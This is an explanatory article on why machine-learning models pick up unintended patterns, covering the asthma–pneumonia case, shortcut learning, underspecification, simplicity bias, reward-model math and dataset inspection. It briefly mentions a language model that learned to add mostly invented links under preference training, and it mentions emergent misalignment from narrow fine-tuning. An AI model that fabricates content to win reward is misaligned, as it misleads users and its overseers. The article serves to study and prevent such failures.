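# Anticipating Unintended Learned Patterns in Machine Learning Models Before Release

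## What an unintended learned pattern is

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its makers choose the examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it does well by that measure. This procedure does not limit the model to the relationships its makers had in mind. An unintended learned pattern is a regularity that a model learns and acts on, although its makers did not mean to teach it. Some of these patterns are only odd, like one language model's habit of bringing up goblins, whose cause is explained in a later section. Others go unnoticed during testing and do damage once people rely on the model, so developers and auditors try to find them before release.

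### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A well-known case comes from a 1990s medical project. Researchers at Pittsburgh and elsewhere hoped that models could one day help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which they could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held the patient's outcome and 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and history of asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The team fitted eight kinds of model to these records to predict which patients would die.

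One of the eight was a rule learner, a program whose output a person can read. In a sample rule from *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen reading is above 47.5 counts as low risk. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the program also produced an unexpected rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population.

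Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team asked about the rule, the project's physicians said it was probably a true pattern in the data. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below average. This explanation is the physicians' judgement, and neither of the two 1990s papers prints the asthma rule. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 records.

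So the rule was true of the records. It was wrong as a guide to who needed a hospital bed. From this database a model could learn

P(death | findings, treated as these hospitals treated such patients),

while a doctor at the point of admission needs

P(death | findings, sent home).

Cooper and colleagues saw the gap and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The assumption fails for asthmatics, because sending them home would take away the treatment that had kept them alive. Better data were hard to get, since the database held only inpatients and a trial that sent patients home at random would have been unethical. Although the asthma pattern endangers patients when a model is used to decide whom to send home, Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want its model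 to include the pattern, because it makes the forecast of deaths more accurate.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, a set of simple computing units connected by numerical weights. On one dataset its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method. On the 14,199 records the advantage was only about 0.02. The team still set the network aside, although nobody had found the asthma pattern in it. Finding the pattern would have been hard because the network consisted of about 600 weights, none of which represented asthma alone. The researchers inferred that the network had learned the same pattern as the rule learner, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

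The 1990s team could have repaired the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They decided against it because they worried that the network had learned other patterns of the same kind that no readable rule had revealed. Hypothetically, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, the network might have learned to treat pregnancy as low risk. The worry proved sound when the readable model of 2015 also assigned lower risk to chronic lung disease and to a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had missed both patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same origin as the asthma pattern. The 2015 model also assigned lower risk to patients with no recorded value for a common kidney test, apparently because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well.

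### Training, parameters and the held-out test

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, which are called its parameters. In the pneumonia network, these were the 600 weights. Training ran through the records of 9,847 patients 20,000 times, comparing the network's output with what had happened to each patient (0 for survival, 1 for death) and shifting the weights slightly to narrow the difference. A model generalises if it also does well on cases that were not used in its training. Developers measure this with a held-out test, in which they set some examples aside and score the finished model on them. The pneumonia team set aside a random 30% of its records, covering 4,352 patients. Such a test is good at catching a model that has memorised its training cases, because memorising them does not help it predict what will happen to new patients.

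The models looked safe by this test. For seven of the eight, at most two people died among the 10% of patients the model rated most likely to live, a group of about 435.

But the random split put patients from the same hospitals in both the training and test sets, and those hospitals routinely sent asthmatics to intensive care. Asthmatics in the test set therefore had the same advantage as those in the training set, and a model that treated asthma as a sign of safety would have scored better for it. Testing on ten times as many patients from the same database would only have made the pattern look more reliable.

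*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could solve this task, because the objects differed in shape, position and number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three rules give the right answer on new pictures made the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which one the network learned. The network scored very well on them, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and object, because it had learned to classify by position.

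The limit is easy to state exactly. Let h be the intended rule, s some other rule, and P the source from which both training and test examples come. Then

|accuracy of h − accuracy of s| ≤ P(h and s give different answers).

If the two rules disagree on one case in 200, their scores on a large same-source test differ by about half a percentage point at most, no matter how badly s does elsewhere. A test on different data can separate the rules, as it did with the stars and moons, but only if someone first suspects that position matters and then varies it. Researchers use the term underspecification when many models fit the data equally well but behave differently in use, which the next section explains.

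### Expressive models

Logistic regression, which the pneumonia team chose over the neural network, computes a risk from a formula of this shape:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here p is the chance of death, each x is a finding and each β is a weight learned during training. The team's version had 20 findings and nine products of findings, such as age multiplied by gender. A statistical procedure selected these terms from candidates the analysts had allowed, and the model cannot represent anything missing from the list.

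An expressive model can fit many different relationships, including ones nobody wrote into it. The pneumonia network received the findings and formed its own combinations of them in a middle layer of eight units. Today's language models have billions of parameters. Bell and Wang (2026) observe in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training data perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds.

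Simple models can learn unintended patterns too. The logistic regression also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive. A more expressive model can hold more patterns and spreads each one over many parameters. Deleting the input behind a pattern is also less effective in such a model. Caruana holds that removing the asthma variable does not solve the problem, and prefers to keep it where people can see and edit its effect. One likely reason is that the records also noted wheezing, from which a flexible model could partly infer who had asthma.

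### Spurious correlations, shortcuts, leakage and plain error

An input feature is any property of an input that a model could respond to, such as a word, a background or a format. A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label (the answer recorded for each example) that holds in the training data but is not part of the intended task. If training uses a score instead of labels, the link is with the score. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link, and it works on familiar data but fails elsewhere. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations, but one leads to a shortcut only if the model learns to use it.

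Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so that correlation exists in the world. If only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, data collection created that correlation. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, which would be present even in a perfectly representative sample.

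Shortcuts in machine learning are also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was in fact reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

Data leakage is a different fault, in which information that should have been unavailable during development influences the model or the choices made in building it. In a mild case from the pneumonia study, the researchers who built the logistic regression had screened its candidate variables on all 14,199 records, including those later used for the test. Cooper and colleagues warn in a footnote that this could bias the result. Leakage makes the test score too high, and cleanly separating the training and test data fixes it, but that separation would not have removed the asthma pattern. Plain error is even easier to notice because it lowers the score on familiar data. For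 example, a model that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails on its own training pictures.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means that the link is not causal, and arises by chance or because some third thing drives both variables. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. They sorted the other justifications into four groups, and many papers fell into more than one:

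| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |

The counts depend on how the reviewers interpreted papers that were often loosely worded, but that is unlikely to explain why the causal sense was so rare. The choice of meaning also affects which real patterns count as spurious. Asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths, so a strict statistician could call the link between asthma and survival causal and therefore not spurious. The link would hold for next year's inpatients but not for patients sent home. Asthma is clearly relevant to pneumonia, but no doctor would consider it a reason to send a patient home, and doing so could kill the patient.

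A developer's assurance that a model is free of spurious correlations means little until the developer has said what the model is for. Saying that the model's learned patterns hold on new data is not enough, because no pattern holds on every kind of data, and Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely specify which kinds they mean.

### Where patterns enter a language model, and where people can catch them

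The pneumonia models learned from one table of records in one round of training. Developers usually train a language model in several stages, each with its own data and measure of success. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of prompts, paired with answers that the developers want the model to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and shifts the model towards responses like the chosen ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward signal, and the training procedure strengthens whatever earns a high score.

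At each stage of training, a model can learn something its designers did not intend. For example, if the people who compare responses tend to pick the longer one, training rewards length itself.

Developers have four opportunities to catch such a pattern. First, they can look for suspicious links in the data. Before the main training run, they can forecast what the model will learn from the data, for instance by running a small trial. After training, they can test the model's behaviour and examine its internal workings. Before release, they can estimate how often a known pattern will show up in use and decide whether that is acceptable. The pneumonia team found its pattern at the third stage, and only by examining a different model from the network it had hoped to use. It then decided not to use the network on patients.

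## Why expressive models learn relationships nobody specified

The network that sorted stars from moons by position used a rule that fitted its training pictures well, and nothing in its training made shape a better rule. Such outcomes are common for four reasons. Expressive models can fit almost any labels, so a good fit does not single out the intended rule. Different rules often score equally well on a held-out test. Training tends to settle on features that are simple or easy to extract, even when others predict the label better. And where a reward signal replaces labels, a single number covers both everything the developers wanted and whatever happens to accompany it.

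### Background and shape in 1,000 images

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and wants a model to tell the animals apart by their shape. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the background agrees with the label in 950 pictures. The shape points to the right label in only 900, because some animals face away or stand behind a fence. If the two kinds of exception occur independently, the pictures divide like this:

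| | Shape right | Shape wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Background wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A model that uses only the background is right on 95% of the pictures, and one that uses only the animal's shape is right on 90%. Each would score about the same on a held-out test. The two features conflict in 140 pictures, and the background gives the right answer in 95 of those, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule for this dataset uses the background alone, and combining it with shape does not improve the answer.

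If the model is then used on zoo pictures, where either animal is as likely to stand on grass as on sand, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50% while the shape rule's stays at 90%. The held-out test therefore ranked the two rules in the wrong order for these pictures.

A model that reports probabilities would use both features, and its errors would be harder to notice. When shape and background agree, the odds in favour of their shared answer are 19 × 9 = 171 to 1. When they conflict, the odds favour the background by 19 to 9, so the model reports 68% confidence in the background's answer. In the zoo pictures, the background is right in only 10% of the conflicts, but the model still reports 68%.

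*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for a family of regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on familiar data. Expressive models also learn shortcuts that do not lower this error.

### Networks can fit labels that follow no rule

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a network can fit by training standard image networks on random labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the training settings the same as for the true labels. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labeled training pictures but 9.78% on the test pictures, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training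 and scored 85.75% on the test pictures. Training accuracy was therefore the same whether or not the labels had anything to do with the pictures.

The result held on ImageNet, a larger dataset with over a million images in 1,000 categories, where a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly when random noise replaced the images themselves. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every training example by learning the remaining regularities and memorising the rest, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

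A network can combine a shortcut with a list of exceptions in the same way. A model could classify the cow and camel pictures by background, memorise the 50 exceptions, and reach 100% training accuracy. A model that classified them by shape could reach the same accuracy by memorising 100 exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any chosen outputs to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network computes

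f(x) = w₁·max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

We can choose the d numbers in a so that a·x is different for every training input, sort the inputs by that value, z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ, and place the thresholds so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on. For the smallest input, only the term with w₁ is above zero. For the next, only the terms with w₁ and w₂ are, and each further input brings in one more weight. We can therefore solve for the weights one at a time, whatever the labels are. This proves only that a perfect fit exists, but in the experiments ordinary training finds one.

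Developers often add regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages complicated fits, such as a penalty on large weights. Two such techniques together raised the CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy on true labels slightly, from 85.75% to 89.05%. But the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of its random labels with regularisation on, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

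This undercut the classical explanation that models generalise because they are too simple to fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the puzzle: such a network generalises well even though the set of functions it can represent is not simple. An explanation of what a network learns therefore has to include the training procedure and the data, not only what the network can represent. An auditor cannot treat low training error as evidence that a model learned the intended rule.

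### Equal scores, different behaviour

If background and shape had each agreed with the label in 95% of the pictures, the two rules would have tied, and there would have been no basis in the scores for returning one model over the other. This problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies it as a key reason why models behave badly in use.

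Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which the best-scoring model has to contain the unwanted pattern. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records is an example of structural conflict, and any accurate model of those records would tend to share the defect. When a problem is underspecified, a sound model may score just as well as a faulty one, and arbitrary details of training decide which one the developer gets.

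A standard epidemic model with two parameters illustrates this. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. An infection with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. In the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first outbreak and about 1.5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, their forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started.

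Their main experiment tested whether the same thing happens in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random details such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures, varying the seed and how they set the starting weights for fine-tuning. They then ran stress tests, each built to probe a particular behaviour. Some used heavily distorted ImageNet pictures, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

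| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little or nothing to predict its score on distorted ones. The increase in variation differed between distortions and was small for changes in brightness. Even when two ResNet-50 copies had similar overall scores on ObjectNet, they gave different answers on 51% of its pictures, compared with about 16% of ordinary pictures.

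The same team found shortcuts whose strength depended on the random seed. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's. To test for gender stereotypes, the team compared how similar each model rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to the same sentence about someone in a particular profession, such as a doctor. They then checked whether the difference followed the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so the training data did not determine how heavily a model would rely on the stereotype.

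The evidence from medical imaging is more mixed. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test, and the difference was larger than sampling error would explain. Ten versions of a skin-disease model varied in accuracy within several skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most of those types.

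A clean audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another trained by the same procedure, even if only the random seed differs, so auditors need to test the exact model that will be released. Fine-tuning on a narrow flaw creates a similar ambiguity, because the same examples fit both "misbehave in this task" and "misbehave everywhere". The broad misbehaviour that can result is called emergent misalignment and is covered in a later section.

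### Simple features and available features

Chance is only one of the factors that decide which rule a model learns. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could specify exactly how simple each feature was. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one number separated positive examples from negative ones, but noise limited that rule to 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the label perfectly, but the label alternated across seven bands of values, so a model needed six thresholds to use it.

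The trained networks scored between 94% and 95% on test data. When the team scrambled the simple number across examples, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the level of guessing. Scrambling all 49 complex numbers made no difference. The networks had relied entirely on the simple number, although any one of the complex numbers would have given a perfect score. Networks of the same kind reached 100% once the team removed the simple number, so they were capable of using the complex ones. A search over training settings such as the learning rate did not change the result.

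The team got a similar result with pictures. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned the digit and ignored the vehicle, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which researchers call simplicity bias. This is a leading explanation of why networks that can memorise noise usually learn something useful instead. Shah and colleagues hypothesised that spurious features tend to be simple, which would explain much of the failure on unfamiliar data. Artificial datasets may exaggerate the effect. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field had no general,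 rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies one and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than current systems. Removing obvious shortcuts may not be enough to prevent harm. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can harm one group even in balanced data, if that group's examples are more complex for the model.

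A feature can also be easy to use because it is prominent. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. In one set of experiments, the intended feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically ideal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. It was almost absent in networks built only from linear operations.

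The team derived a condition for when availability outweighs predictivity. Let a be the strength of a feature's signal and let μ be the distance of its class average from zero, in standard deviations, which grows with predictivity. A nonlinear network is then more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

μ is about 1.04 for a feature that is 85% predictive and 1.28 for one that is 90% predictive. The less predictive feature therefore dominates once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The derivation covers very wide two-layer networks and uses several approximations. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

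The area a feature covers in a picture has much the same effect as signal strength. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it over-relied on the larger object even when the smaller one was more predictive. This may be why backgrounds so often become shortcuts. In pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour.

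Someone inspecting a dataset could therefore start with features that are large, uniform or readable from surface details, even if they are less strongly linked to the label than the intended feature is. Measuring availability directly is harder. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are difficult to separate in practice. When the data contains several shortcuts, the measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

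### Larger models

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that making a model larger could make it rely more on a shortcut. They trained networks to recognise blonde hair in celebrity photographs, where most blonde people were women. During training they gave each combination of hair colour and gender the same total weight, however rare it was. They then measured error on the combination each network handled worst, which for the large networks was blonde men. This error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for the largest ones, although the largest had lower average error.

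They argue that a small network cannot memorise the rare cases, and since those cases carry heavy weight, it scores better with features that work for every group. A large network can memorise them, and once it fits them perfectly, the extra weight no longer has much effect. The network then tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. With the cows and camels, that means using the background and memorising 50 exceptions instead of 100. The team proved a version of this for a simplified linear model.

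The finding that larger models rely more on shortcuts applies only under certain conditions. Without the extra weight on rare groups, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. In simulations, increasing model size hurt worst-group performance only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was clear enough relative to the intended one. With groups of equal size, the larger models did better on the worst group.

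The more recent paper *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains what additional size lets a language model learn. The researchers pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, one of which was to compare pairs of tokens (the units of text a model reads) according to a hidden order. The frequency of a task ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of training data to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare, and they could also solve examples that had not appeared in training.

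In the mathematical model behind this work, a feature's usefulness is

u = π × λ,

where π is the frequency of the task and λ is the amount of that task's error the feature removes. A model with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones, so rare tasks lose out in a small model. Small models also forget. Each update for a common task can overwrite what the model has just learned from a rare one. When the researchers kept the total number of rare examples constant but delivered them in widely spaced bursts, small models lost most of the learning between bursts, while larger ones retained more of it and built on it.

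Huang and colleagues did not test shortcuts, and their largest model is small by current standards. But the mechanism does not depend on whether the developer wanted the model to learn the pattern. A larger model should be able to retain a rare unintended pattern that a smaller one would lose. It should also be better at retaining the rare examples that contradict a shortcut and learning what they have in common. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the data, as it did in the 2020 simulations. Either way, a developer who checks a dataset by training a small model on it may miss patterns that the full-size model will learn.

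Using a larger model does not necessarily resolve underspecification. BiT, which is larger than ResNet-50, was far more accurate on distorted pictures. Accuracy varied less among copies of BiT than among copies of ResNet-50 when pictures were pixelated, but more when the contrast changed. BiT also had far more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### A reward is one number

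In preference training and reinforcement learning, developers usually want several things from a response at once, but the training procedure raises a single score. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard piece of mathematics to show what this does. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, and let π₀ be the model before this stage of training. The usual aim is to find the π that maximises

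E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r is the reward, and E is its average over the model's responses. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over those responses. It measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and is zero if the model has not moved and positive otherwise. A larger β penalizes movement more.

The best policy, as researchers call a model's rule for choosing responses, is

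π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Putting this into the aim and cancelling π₀ leaves

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The term with Z(x) is the same for every π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So the optimum keeps the starting model's responses, multiplies the probability of each by exp(r/β), and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

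Now suppose the reward combines several concepts, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. If cᵢ is a score for how well a response satisfies concept i, and r is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, then

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × c₁^(1/β) × c₂^(1/β) × … × cₙ^(1/β).

Each concept has its own multiplier, including any that the developers never meant to reward. For this split, Bhalla and colleagues assume that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent, which real behaviours often are not. If detailed answers also tend to be long, the same rewards could fit more credit for detail and less for length, or the reverse, and the data may not show which split is right.

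For example, suppose raters want accurate answers, but the responses they choose also contain more links than the ones they reject. The reward learned from these choices adds log 2 for accuracy and log 3 for links. Suppose also that the starting model produces four kinds of response equally often: accurate with links, accurate without links, inaccurate with links, and inaccurate without links.

| Response | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
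|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with links | 25% | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate, no links | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| Inaccurate, with links | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| Inaccurate, no links | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 67% with β = 1 and to 80% with β = 0.5, so the training appears to have worked, even though inaccurate answers with links are now more common than accurate answers without them. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a similar real case, in which a model gave many more links after preference training, almost all of them invented.

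The independence assumption makes it possible to assign a share of the reward to each concept, but correlated properties increase without it. Let f be any measurable property of a response, such as its length, and let E[f] be its average under π*. Differentiating that average with respect to 1/β gives

dE[f]/d(1/β) = E[f·r] − E[f]·E[r] = Cov(f, r).

As the reward gains influence, every property that correlates positively with it among the model's current responses becomes more common.

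An increase in links during training can be harmless. If the reward depends only on accuracy and accurate answers usually contain links, links will become more common because accurate answers do, while inaccurate answers with links will become rarer. The increase is harmful when links themselves raise the reward. The number of links rises in both cases, so a developer cannot distinguish them by counting. Instead, the developer can compare the rewards of two responses that are equally accurate and differ only in whether they contain links.

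The reward often comes from a second model trained on preference data to predict which response people chose. This model can learn to reward links for the same reasons that image models learn shortcuts. Links are easy to detect and accuracy is hard to judge, much as a background is easier to extract than a shape.

Under this formula, a response with zero probability under π₀ also has zero probability under π*, so the reward can only amplify what the starting model already produces. But rare behaviour can grow quickly. If one kind of response makes up 0.1% of the starting model's output and earns 5β more reward than everything else, the optimal policy produces it about 13% of the time. A developer who samples 100 responses before training would probably not see that kind of response.

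## Inspecting a dataset for unwanted correlations

A developer who already suspects that raters favour links can check by counting links in the chosen and rejected responses before any training. Usually, though, developers don't yet know which feature to check. An inspection therefore starts with what people know about the data's origins, moves on to counts and small test models, and ends with tools that suggest features nobody listed.

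### Listing the sources and their purposes

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets manufacturers supply with electronic components. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts over fifty questions in this document. The most useful questions for finding spurious correlations cover what task the creators had in mind, how they chose the examples, who collected them, and whether anyone observed the recorded facts directly or inferred them. Creators should read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations exclude training datasets without datasheets from their registries. But Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so someone still has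 to check the contents.

Developers of language models need this record for each part of the training mixture. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each aimed at one behaviour. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, the model may learn that formal language signals a request for code. Developers can find this correlation only by comparing the coding dataset with the others, because every prompt in the coding dataset asks for code.

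A practical record therefore has one row per source, listing the intended behaviour, who or what wrote the prompts, the prompts' usual style, and the source's share of the mixture. It should also note where the behaviour ought to stop. Murray and colleagues observe that training data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely specifies every case in which it should. For example, the dataset has a gap if no source contains formal prompts that ask for something other than code.

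Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

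### Counting features against labels and sources

The next step is to cross-tabulate, which means counting how often each feature occurs with each label and in each source. Candidates include length, language, formatting, date, author and whether a value is missing. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Their counts make a simple table of source against label:

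| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

A model that could tell where an X-ray came from would have a lot of information about its label. The difference in labels between hospitals has at least two likely causes. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. In addition, the software that labelled those images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. An inspector should therefore record the labelling method as a feature too.

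Repeating the count within each source, such as each hospital, helps show where a correlation comes from. If a feature predicts the label in the pooled data but not within any one hospital, it probably just indicates which hospital the data came from. If the feature predicts the label within every hospital, balancing the hospitals will not remove the correlation.

### Models that see only part of the input

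Counting checks one listed feature at a time. Training a model on only part of the input is a quicker way to find out whether that part is enough to predict the label. The model should fail if the task requires the rest of the input.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inspected SNLI, a dataset for testing whether models can reason about pairs of sentences, for unwanted correlations. To create the pairs, crowd workers received an image caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one that must be true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that can't be true (contradiction). Nobody should be able to tell which type a hypothesis is without reading the premise.

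The team trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only their words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right 67.0% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for that guess.

The workers' habits explain much of the correlation between wording and labels. They often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because many of the original pictures showed dogs. Neutral sentences tended to be longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral. One habit may have come from the instructions. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and their sample entailment mentioned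 animals outdoors. Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly tied to entailment. A datasheet should therefore include the annotators' instructions.

Full models also seem to have used these clues. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had classified correctly, but 72.7% on the rest. Some of the remaining examples may be harder for other reasons, so the gap is not an exact measure of reliance on the clues. The lower score is far above chance, which suggests that the model had learned more than the clues.

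The same test works on metadata, the information stored alongside an example. Take the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images labelled as pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of the others. Suppose a rule ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Counting ties as half, its AUC is the average of those two shares:

(0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86.

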